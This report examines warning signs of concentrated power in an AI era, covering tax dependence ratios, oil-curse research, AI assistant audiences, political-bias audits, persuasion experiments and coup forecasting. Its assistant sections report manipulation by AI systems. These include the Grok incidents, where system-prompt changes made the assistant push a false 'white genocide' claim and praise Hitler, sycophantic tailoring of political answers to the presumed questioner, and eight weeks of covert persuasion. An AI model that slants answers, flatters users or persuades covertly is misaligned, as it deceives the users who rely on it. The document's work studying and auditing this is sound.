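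Neither allegation was that a few insiders had seized control, and resignations are generally weak evidence of such capture because safety staff leave for many reasons. Some invented rates illustrate why a specific document is much stronger evidence than a general warning. Suppose that in any year a senior safety employee resigns in protest at 30% of ordinary developers and 60% of captured ones. An observer who put the chance that a company had been captured at 1% should raise it to about 2% after a resignation. Now suppose a former employee produces a record showing that an executive removed every other approver from the training process, and that such a record would surface at 20% of captured companies but only 0.5% of ordinary ones. The same observer should move from 1% to about 29%.

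Departures can also make capture easier. Someone who resigns over safety would probably have questioned an improper order, and the company may replace them with a more compliant employee or an AI system. Observers should therefore ask who or what took over a departing reviewer's powers, even if the resignation letter contains nothing new.

### How whistleblowing rules affect what becomes known

Employees who stay can report problems, but their reports may never reach the public. OpenAI says its staff have the right to report to government agencies, including the securities regulator and California's attorney general, and it offers an anonymous line for internal reports. Its own legal, compliance, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. This may work well for misconduct by a middle manager, but less well for misconduct by the company's leaders.

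OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to report conduct that might violate company policies. An employee who saw a chief executive gain sole control over training goals might not think this qualified, because it could be legal and the executive might have approved the policy. A rule that listed such changes as reportable would give outsiders a better chance of hearing about them.

Confidentiality agreements can also keep information from regulators. According to Longterm Wiki, a US senator wrote to OpenAI in August 2024 to request records about non-disclosure agreements, after whistleblowers complained that the agreements illegally restricted disclosures to regulators. As with surveillance abuse, a lack of public complaints may only mean that people cannot safely make them.

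## Tax and labour statistics: how far states depend on their citizens

Most governments publish where their revenue comes from, so outsiders can study it without help from insiders. These accounts matter because a ruler who needs people's taxes and work has a reason to bargain with them, and that reason would be weaker if AI companies supplied most of the state's revenue.

### The bargain between rulers and taxpayers

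Historians of early modern England and France trace the demand for representation to monarchs' attempts to raise taxes. Taxpayers who could move their wealth out of reach could bargain. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to labour. A state that wants a productive economy needs educated workers, so it pays for schools. It also needs most people to pay their taxes voluntarily. They suggest that this dependence on citizens may do more than elections to keep states working for them.

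If AI did much of the work, it would also generate much of the tax revenue, and the state would lose less by neglecting its citizens or cutting back their rights. This could happen while elections continued and people grew richer. For example, if an economy doubled in size while labour's share of it fell from 60% to 45%, total pay would rise by half, but the state would depend less on workers for its revenue.

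*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Its title adapts the term "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Like oil, advanced AI needs enormous investment, and a few organisations are likely to control it. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to stop investing in people once people no longer bring in money. Their argument assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace most labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

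Rulers with little incentive to look after their people vary in how they treat them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 deaths per 1,000 births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, political scientists quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

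### What oil did to democracy

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets its income largely from natural resources or other outside payments instead of from taxing its citizens. These states are the closest historical test of the argument.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. The model related each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10, to its oil exports five years earlier, and controlled for income, religion, past regime and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A state that relied on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lose 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if annual income were $800 per person, but by only 0.16 if it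 were $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products, whose production employs many more people, did not have this effect.

Ross also tested whether taxation explained the result. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services were more democratic, and adding this share to the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Low taxation may therefore explain part of the effect, but the link between taxation and democracy disappeared when Ross used tax data from two or three years earlier. The measure also grouped company taxes with income taxes, so it would not have distinguished a state funded by taxes on AI companies from one funded by taxes on workers.

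A bigger problem is that oil states differ from other states in many lasting ways. Researchers can remove permanent differences with fixed effects, which essentially compare each country with itself over time. Ross used fixed effects and reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) made this their central criticism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Using fixed effects and data going back to 1800, they found no evidence that natural resources hold back democracy. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined individually, only eight showed possible signs of a resource curse.

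Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the curse began around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that oil states became somewhat more democratic over time, but had not compared them with other states, which changed much more.

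This reply is persuasive about the direction of the effect, because the result also holds with fixed effects. The size of the effect is much less certain. In the model, a large rise in oil income ($2,618 per person) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the turning point is set at 1980, but by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984. Andersen and Ross also acknowledge that they cannot prove that the transfer of profits to governments caused the change.

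All these studies relied on oil production or exports, or on patchy revenue data. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) used the then-new Government Revenue Dataset to calculate "tax reliance", the share of revenue that comes from taxes other than those on resource companies. It grouped taxes on resource companies with royalties because neither requires a government to bargain with the public. Between 1990 and 2010, 29 countries had an average tax reliance below 60%. Only three of them (Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela) had an average democracy score of at least 50 out of 100.

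In one of their main models, a ten-percentage-point fall in tax reliance lowered the democracy score by 1.8 points the next year. A simpler fixed-effects model, which they consider biased, showed almost no effect. The evidence that non-tax income harms democracy was more consistent than the evidence that taxation helps it. The published version, *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), concludes that the relationship develops over the long term and that oil accounts for most of it, because governments capture oil income more effectively than mining income.

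On balance, resource income has probably helped autocracies survive since about 1980. The evidence that it undermines established democracies is much weaker, which matters here because the leading American AI companies are based in one. Andersen and Ross cite research that found no average effect on democracies. Latin America is an exception to the pattern among autocracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Thad Dunning, whose research it draws on, suggests that in very unequal countries resource income makes the rich less afraid of democracy, because voters have less need to tax them.

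### Where AI income differs from oil

Before the 1970s, oil income went to companies first, and Andersen and Ross found no oil curse in that period. Since then, most oil income has gone directly to governments. AI income goes to companies first, as oil income once did. If the timing of the oil curse is a guide, the warning sign is a government taking over an AI developer or claiming most of its profits.

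A government could also leave the companies private and tax them heavily. The theory of tax bargaining predicts that it would then bargain with the companies. If three developers paid a third of all taxes and could move their data centres abroad, their executives might gain the kind of influence over policy that taxpayers once won from monarchs. Citizens would lose influence in either case, but here power would move to the companies rather than to the government.

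Drago and Laine give two reasons why AI could be worse than oil. Oil states still need workers, administrators, soldiers and police, and AI might replace many of them. Unlike AI, oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do.

But AI may be less profitable than oil, because developers can build competing models while nobody can create a new oil field. If competition pushed prices close to costs, most of the gains would go to the businesses and households that use AI, and a government would have less concentrated profit to fund itself from. Workers could still lose their leverage, but the government's revenue would not come from a handful of companies.

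### Calculating a dependence ratio

Drago and Laine write that the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' revenue starts to look like that of resource states such as Norway and Saudi Arabia. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. But this is a poor warning sign, because Norway already shows it and is one of the world's most successful democracies.

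A more direct measure is the share of a state's revenue that depends on ordinary people. This dependence ratio is D = (W + H)/T, where W is revenue from taxes on wages, H is revenue from taxes on ordinary household spending, and T is total revenue.

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the US federal government raised about $5,240 billion. In rounded Treasury figures, this included $2,660 billion from individual income tax, $1,750 billion from payroll taxes, $450 billion from corporate tax, and $300 billion from customs and excise duties. The accounts do not separate tax on wages from tax on investments and business income. If wages provided 70% of individual income tax, and households ultimately paid the customs and excise duties, then taxes on wages and household purchases made up about 75% of federal revenue. That share would be about 70% if wages provided 60% of individual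 income tax, and about 80% if they provided 80%.

Now suppose that wages fall by a quarter, from 60% of the US economy (the figure Kulveit and colleagues give) to 45%. For simplicity, the economy stays the same size, and revenue from taxes on wages and household spending also falls by a quarter. The table shows what happens if new taxes on AI companies replace all the lost revenue, and if nothing replaces it.

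| Federal revenue ($ billion) | 2025 | Lower wages, new AI taxes | Lower wages, no new taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 3,612 | 2,709 | 2,709 |
| Taxes on household spending | 300 | 225 | 225 |
| Taxes on companies | 450 | 1,428 | 450 |
| Everything else | 878 | 878 | 878 |
| Total | 5,240 | 5,240 | 4,262 |
| Dependence ratio | 75% | 56% | 69% |

With the new taxes, companies would provide 27% of federal revenue, close to the share that Norway gets from oil. If taxes on wages and spending initially provide a share D of revenue, and the amount they raise falls by a fraction x, their share falls to (1 − x)D when other taxes replace the lost revenue, and to (1 − x)D/(1 − xD) when none do.

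The last column shows a weakness of the ratio. A government that failed to tax AI companies would appear more dependent on its citizens than one that taxed them, although it would have almost a fifth less revenue. Analysts should therefore publish the total raised from wages and household spending alongside the ratio. The federal figures also omit state and local taxes, many of which fall on household spending, and they leave out borrowing, which can postpone a government's need to tax.

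### What the available statistics can show

The OECD's annual *Revenue Statistics* is the most convenient source for comparing rich countries. It separates personal income tax, social contributions, corporate tax and taxes on consumption. However, each edition appears late in the year and has only provisional figures for the previous year, so a change in January 2026 might not show up until late 2027. The personal income tax figures also do not separate wages from investment income, and the corporate tax figures do not separate AI companies from other companies.

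The Government Revenue Dataset covers far more countries (188 in its original version), including many where democracy is weaker. But it would not show the change in the table, because it counts taxes on AI companies as ordinary taxes. American tax reliance would stay near 100% while the dependence ratio fell from 75% to 56%. If governments published what AI companies pay, the dataset's compilers could separate those taxes, as they already do for oil companies. For longer comparisons, *Financing the State* records central governments' tax revenue by type from 1800, but it ends in 2012.

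Labour-share estimates may give an earlier signal, because official American figures appear every quarter. But the estimates depend on how much of a self-employed person's income statisticians count as pay for work. They also count an AI researcher's multimillion-dollar salary as labour income, so the labour share could hold steady while pay became concentrated in a few companies. The official share for American businesses has drifted down since about 2000, long before current AI systems existed, so a further fall would not by itself be evidence of automation. All these series depend on honest reporting, and governments sometimes falsify statistics.

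### Why missing jobs are hard to attribute to AI

Employment figures are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if an earlier trend had continued, because 700,000 had disappeared and companies had never created the other 800,000.

More than half of this gap would be growth that did not happen, so the size of the gap would depend on assuming that the old trend would have continued. Companies might also have hired less because they had overhired in earlier years or because interest rates had risen. A stronger test would compare similar occupations that differ in how much of their work AI can do, and check whether hiring fell most where companies had adopted AI.

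Even if AI had caused the whole gap, the effect would be barely visible in tax statistics. If each missing job would have brought in $25,000 in federal income and payroll taxes, the loss would be $37.5 billion, or 0.7% of federal revenue. The loss would be smaller if some of the people affected found other work. If taxes on AI companies replaced that money, the dependence ratio would fall by less than one percentage point.

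Changes in tax policy can easily hide a shift of that size. Calculated the same way, the American ratio rose from about 73% in 2024 to 75% in 2025. Customs revenue more than doubled after the government imposed new tariffs, and corporate tax receipts fell. Someone using the ratio as a warning sign would have concluded that the government was becoming more dependent on ordinary people, when it had mainly changed what it taxed. Analysts could reduce this problem by recalculating each year's ratio using tax rates from a fixed base year.

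### Why a lower ratio may do no harm

Citizens who earn no wages can still vote for a government that taxes AI profits and distributes the money, which would lower the dependence ratio while making people more secure. Norway has done something similar with oil. Its sovereign wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. But Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it. They also expect competition between states to discourage generous payments, since a country that taxed its AI companies to fund the payments might fall behind.

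Pensioners are another reason for doubt, because politicians in rich democracies are often reluctant to cut their benefits even though they pay little tax on wages. Welfare states can clearly support a large group that no longer works. It is less clear that they could support most of the population this way, because today's workers help to fund pensions through their taxes and defend them partly because they expect to receive them.

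The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A leader who had already weakened the legislature might cut income tax to please voters and fund the government from AI profits instead. The falling ratio would then be a consequence of concentrated power and would come too late to warn of it. Ross thought reverse causation could not explain the link between taxation and democracy, because democratic governments would avoid unpopular taxes. But in Prichard and colleagues' data, more democracy predicted higher taxation later, and higher taxation also predicted more democracy. Democracy may raise taxation because people pay more willingly when they have a say in how the government spends the money.

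Budget law can help distinguish a harmless fall in the ratio from a dangerous one. After the nationalisations of the 1970s, many rulers used state oil companies to control patronage and keep the transactions secret. A legislature can refuse to let the executive spend AI revenue that goes into the ordinary budget, but it loses that power if the revenue goes into a fund that the leader controls. The law creating such a fund may be public years before the revenue becomes large.

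## Usage surveys, audits and experiments on AI assistants as sources of information

Citizens who have lost their leverage as workers and taxpayers can still vote, but a vote protects them only if they know what their rulers are doing. Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini about the world, and a few companies control the instructions those assistants follow. Whether this gives the companies power over public opinion depends on how many people rely on each assistant for political information, whether its answers are slanted, and whether slanted answers change minds.

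### How many people use each assistant

OpenAI's Adam Fry said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. Google announced in August that the Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026).

Gemini's monthly count includes everyone who opened the app even once that month, so it is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count. Gemini's average weekly audience could be anywhere from about 230 million, if each user opened the app in only one week, to 1 billion, if they all used it every week. ChatGPT therefore has the larger weekly audience, but it could be anywhere from 1.2 to about 5 times the size of Gemini's.

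Companies also vary what they count. CTV News quotes an OpenAI announcement of "more than one billion active users" that gives no time period. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported another billion monthly users for AI Mode, its conversational search feature. Many people probably use both AI Mode and the Gemini app, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

The Reuters Institute (2026) at the University of Oxford bases its annual report on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source. Press Gazette notes that this use is not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States.

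A third of people who get news from chatbots ask them how reliable a news source is. This use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low. An assistant can therefore affect both what people read and how much they trust other sources.

In the survey, a little under half of the people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original article. The reported figure is 4%, but that is a share of all respondents, and only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. People may overstate how often they check.

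### Why users and attention differ

*Media Power* (Prat, 2015) defines a media owner's power as the ability to make voters elect a candidate they would reject if reporting were unbiased, and proposes measuring it by how voters divide their attention among news sources. A voter who follows n sources gives each 1/n of their attention. A source's attention share, a, is the average of these fractions across all voters, counting zero for those who never use it. In the simplest version, the owner's power is a/(1 − a), up to a maximum of 1.

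This comes from a model in which each voter remembers one news item, drawn at random from the sources they follow, and votes for the candidate it favours. Candidate B is better, so a share q of honest news items favours B. One owner, who supplies a share a of the items voters remember, publishes only items that favour candidate A. B then gets (1 − a)q of the votes, and A wins if that is less than half, which means q is below 1/(2(1 − a)). Prat doubles this limit and subtracts 1, which gives a/(1 − a), so that 0 means no influence and 1 means complete control.

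Prat's example has ten equal groups of voters. A television channel reaches three groups. Two of them follow nothing else, and the third follows one other source. A website reaches five groups, but three of them each follow two other sources, and the remaining two each follow three.

| | Television channel | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters reached | 30% | 50% |
| Attention share | 10% + 10% + 5% = 25% | 3 × 3.33% + 2 × 2.5% = 15% |
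| Power | 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 | 0.15/0.85 = 0.18 |

The website has two-thirds more users but only about half the power, because its users can compare it with other sources.

The ranking depends on how much voters remember. Prat also calculates a worst case, in which some groups remember a single item and others remember many, and the website then ranks slightly ahead. In American data from 2012, however, the main news companies ranked almost identically in both versions.

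These values are upper limits, because the model assumes voters never suspect bias or abandon a biased source. Prat also used research on how Fox News affected American elections to estimate that 91% of voters are immune to manipulation. If only the other 9% can be swayed, the television channel's power falls from 0.33 to about 0.02.

Suppose 10% of voters use a particular assistant for news. One in ten of these users has no other source, and the rest each follow four others. The assistant's attention share is 1% + 9%/5, or 2.8%, and its power is at most about 0.03. The same assistant could still dominate its own market. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined, so ChatGPT had 80% of the total time. An HHI based on time spent in AI apps would be at least 6,400, although assistants still receive little of the public's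 attention to news.

Regulators have used attention shares before. *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how Britain's competition authority calculated them when it reviewed a proposed takeover of the broadcaster Sky in 2017. The merged group would have had about 10% of the attention Britons gave to news, and the authority recommended allowing the deal only if the buyer sold Sky News.

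Assistants are harder to fit into this measure because one answer may summarise three newspapers. If researchers credited all the attention to the newspapers, the measure would assign the assistant no power, even though its developer can influence which facts the answer includes. Crediting it all to the assistant would overlook the newspapers' part in what users learn. The surveys Prat used also did not ask how long people spent on each source, so an hour with an assistant would count the same as a radio bulletin.

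### Errors are not the same as slant

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest international tests of assistants' answers about news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and commentary added by the assistant.

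"News Integrity in AI Assistants", a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy, at 20%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity averaged about 34%. In the BBC's own sample, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier test to 37%.

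The questions included an instruction to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible, so the results may not match what people get when they ask in their own words. Broadcasters also have an interest in showing that assistants handle their journalism badly. The responses date from May and June 2025, so the error rates do not describe today's assistants.

More importantly for power concentration, the test measured quality rather than slant. An assistant can often get death tolls wrong without favouring anyone. An assistant could also mislead using only true statements, by consistently leaving out facts that embarrass one party. The EBU's reviewers could have looked for slant by recording whom each error helped.

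### What political audits measure

Researchers usually test assistants for political slant by giving them opinion surveys. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gave three such surveys to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and collected 30,990 responses. All six leaned left. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans 70% to 77% of the time.

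Törnberg and Schimmel then changed only the information given to the models about the person asking. When that person claimed to be a conservative Republican, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 14% to 43% of the questions. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to between 85% and 93%. They also asked the models which answer the default questioner wanted to hear, and 75% of the time the models chose the one that Democrats prefer. They conclude that audits partly measure how a model adapts its answers to the presumed questioner.

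The wording of the Republican version, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," is a weakness because a model could interpret it as a request to answer as a Republican. The shift would then partly measure instruction-following. Even so, the experiment shows that an audit using a single questioner cannot establish what answers other users will get.

Small changes in format also affect results. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer order and other conditions. They warn that running a questionnaire only once mixes a model's real tendencies with the effects of the test itself.

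A slant that stayed the same whoever asked and matched the interests of the assistant's owner would be a more worrying sign than a tendency to agree with everyone. An assistant that agrees with everyone may deepen political divisions, but it does not give its developer control over what people believe. To detect a slant that favors the owner, auditors need to ask about the owner, its competitors and the laws that affect it, as well as about political topics such as abortion and taxes.

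### How one instruction changed Grok

In May 2025, Grok, an assistant developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated topics, including baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives along with each conversation. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, which xAI attributed to an update that had been active for 16 hours.

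A newspaper owner who wanted every article to mention the same false claim would need the help of editors and reporters, and any of them could refuse or tell a rival paper. Someone who can edit an AI assistant's system prompt needs far less help, because the same few sentences apply to every conversation that uses the prompt and nobody has to write each answer.

These incidents are much weaker evidence that such a change could stay secret. Users noticed the May change quickly because Grok raised South Africa in conversations about sport. A competent manipulator would change the assistant's answers only in relevant conversations, so the known cases probably over-represent clumsy attempts.

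### How much one conversation can change opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which the researchers had told which position to argue for. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. In a follow-up with an earlier version of GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained after a month.

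The results suggest that having the most computing power makes a developer's models only modestly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much compute would increase its persuasive effect by 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of equal size differed by 3.5 points because of their later training. The researchers also raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9 by selecting its most persuasive replies, matching a much larger GPT-4o. A small group could therefore build a persuasive model, but it would still need the kind of audience that large companies already have.

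Models that used the most factual claims in their arguments were the most persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate.

Assistants can influence users' opinions without debating them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and a survey afterwards found that their views had shifted towards that side.

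beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the abstract of a larger follow-up from March 2026, with 2,582 participants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warnings about it made no meaningful difference.

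The writing experiments are closer to ordinary use than a debate with a chatbot is, since people already use autocomplete at work. But the researchers chose the topics, and they measured attitudes right after the task, so the results do not show how long the change lasts.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues tested how an AI assistant affects people's views when they choose their own topics. They built an assistant and recruited registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the assistant argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups used an ordinary assistant, and some of their members had one openly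 persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The effect of the hidden persuasion was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group had still seen no mention by the end. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the assistant more chances to bring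 up basic income were no more persuaded.

Timing may account for some of the rest. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a hidden argument. Among those who had a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours, the effect of hidden arguments was 0.099, though this comparison was not planned in advance.

This is the best available evidence on everyday use, and it makes secretly taking over public opinion look much harder than the shorter experiments suggest. But it covers only one issue and one cautious instruction. A company could also train a model to persuade, choose which sources it cites, or slant its answers on many topics over several years.

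Even a small effect could matter in a close election. If 30% of voters used one assistant and it raised their support for a proposal by 1 percentage point, the proposal's vote share would rise by 0.3 points and its margin by 0.6.

### What could limit an assistant's influence

People who use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely already. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. Chatbot news users are therefore likely to hear other accounts, but this protection would weaken if assistants replaced other sources instead of adding to them.

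Competition may also discourage manipulation, because a company that manipulated its users might lose some of them to competitors. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people who received hidden arguments were slightly more likely to consider the assistant biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not use it any less during the study, when the researchers were paying them to use it, so we don't know whether they would have left. Competition would not help if a government persuaded all the main companies to adopt the same slant.

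Knowing about a bias may reduce its effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people were harder to persuade when they thought a model was politically biased. Disclosing only that AI wrote a message seems to do much less. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written messages moved opinions on policy by 9.7 points out of 100, and that labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference.

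Assistants can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. A shift in opinion alone is therefore not a sign of manipulation. Researchers also have to check whether people's beliefs became more accurate, and whether the assistant argued as hard against falsehoods that helped its owner as against other falsehoods.

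### The records that outsiders lack

With access to query logs, researchers could measure how often people ask AI assistants about politics and see what answers they get. Companies can publish summaries of these logs without releasing private conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations from September 2026, in which about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and about 5.8% touched on politics, policy or social issues more broadly. Such summaries would be more useful if every large company used the same categories and an outsider could check the sampling. They would also need to cover the assistants' answers, because topic counts cannot show whether those answers are slanted.

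Personalised answers are harder to study because an assistant may remember a user's job, religion and earlier questions, while auditors usually start with a blank account. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that a single sentence about the user can change the answers a great deal, so months of remembered conversations might change them more. Auditors could ask the same questions from accounts with different histories, or ask volunteers for their transcripts. Volunteers may not resemble other users, but their transcripts would show what people actually asked and what the assistant answered.

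Audits also need to be frequent, because an annual test would probably miss a slant that a company introduced a month before an election and removed the day after. The EBU has called on developers to publish their results regularly by language and market, but it does not appear to have repeated its own international test.

Even a restrained slant may be fairly easy to detect with the right test. Velez and colleagues' assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, so 100 similar conversations would have about a 97% chance of including at least one mention. But ordinary assistants sometimes mention it too, so to recognise a change, an auditor would need a record of how often the assistant used to raise the subject. The auditor would have to start collecting that record before there was any reason for suspicion.

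## Statistical forecasts of coups, instability and democratic decline

Researchers who study coups and civil wars have decades of records, so they can fit a statistical model to past cases, test it on later ones and count its errors. Nobody can do this yet for AI-enabled power concentration, but forecasts of coups and civil wars show how much warning is possible for related events, and how many false alarms come with it.

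### How researchers train and score a model

Researchers usually treat each country in each year (a "country-year") as one observation, so Kenya in 1998 and Kenya in 1999 are separate. For each observation, they record predictors such as income and type of government, and whether an event such as a coup followed within a year or two. They use the earlier years to estimate how much weight to give each predictor, then apply those weights to later years and compare the forecasts with what happened. They test on later years because a model with enough predictors can fit almost any set of past events and still predict new ones poorly.

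Such a model produces a probability for each country, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a probability triggers an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of events preceded by an alarm, specificity is the share of non-events without an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms followed by an event. A lower threshold catches more events but sets off more false alarms.

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017* gave Burundi the highest risk of a coup attempt, at 12%. If ten countries each had a 10% risk, there would be one attempt on average, but if the risks were independent, there would still be a 35% chance of none. A year without attempts would therefore be only weak evidence against the forecasts.

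### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an event occurs in 2% of country-years, and a model correctly classifies 80% of country-years with the event and 80% of those without it. In 1,000 country-years, the model flags 16 of the 20 events and raises 196 false alarms in the other 980. Only 16 of the 212 alarms, or 7.5%, are correct. This share, called precision, is ps/(ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)), where p is the base rate, s is sensitivity and c is specificity.

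An alarm still raises the estimated risk from 2% to 7.5%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.5%. Whether a 7.5% risk justifies action depends on the action's drawbacks. Specificity would have to rise from 80% to 98.4% for half the alarms to be right at the same sensitivity. The percentage of correct forecasts is a misleading score for rare events, because a forecaster who never gave a warning would be right 98% of the time here.

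Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the model stays the same. EIFO's *De mest risikable politiske regimer i 2025*, a report from Denmark's export and investment fund, describes a notable rise in coup attempts since 2020, especially in the Sahel. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* reports that the rate at which countries drop to a lower regime category has varied between about 1.4% and 10% a year. The precision of the 80% model would be 5% at the lower rate and 31% at the higher one.

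### The Political Instability Task Force model

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues built the best-known model of this kind for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, and published it in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. The model covers civil wars, mass killings by the state and "adverse regime changes", which are mostly abrupt shifts from democracy to autocracy. The researchers found 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, a base rate of 1.9%.

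Because the events were rare, the researchers used a method from medicine. They matched each of 117 usable cases with three stable countries from the same region and year, and compared conditions two years before the crisis. Of the many variables they tried, only four improved the forecasts: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state-led discrimination against a minority.

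Regime type was the strongest predictor of instability. The odds of instability were about 37 times higher in partial democracies with factionalism (polarised, winner-take-all politics) than in full autocracies. The odds in full democracies did not differ significantly from those in full autocracies.

In their main test, Goldstone and colleagues simulated forecasts for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to set the weights. They counted a country as an alarm if its score was in the top fifth that year.

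| | Instability two years later | No instability |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

Sensitivity was 86% and specificity 81%, but precision was only 7.2%, compared with a base rate of 1.7%. The result is almost the same as in the invented example.

The 233 false alarms are country-years, so a fragile state that stayed calm for a decade could account for ten of them. Some also came before a real crisis. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the top tenth of risk have a crisis within five years. The model is better at predicting where instability is likely than when it will start. It was still about 75% accurate using data from four years before the crisis.

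In the matched samples, a crisis followed in 87% of the country-years in the top tenth of risk. That rate is high partly because crises made up a quarter of each sample by design. In the test on all countries, the top tenth contained about 125 country-years and 14 crises, or 11%.

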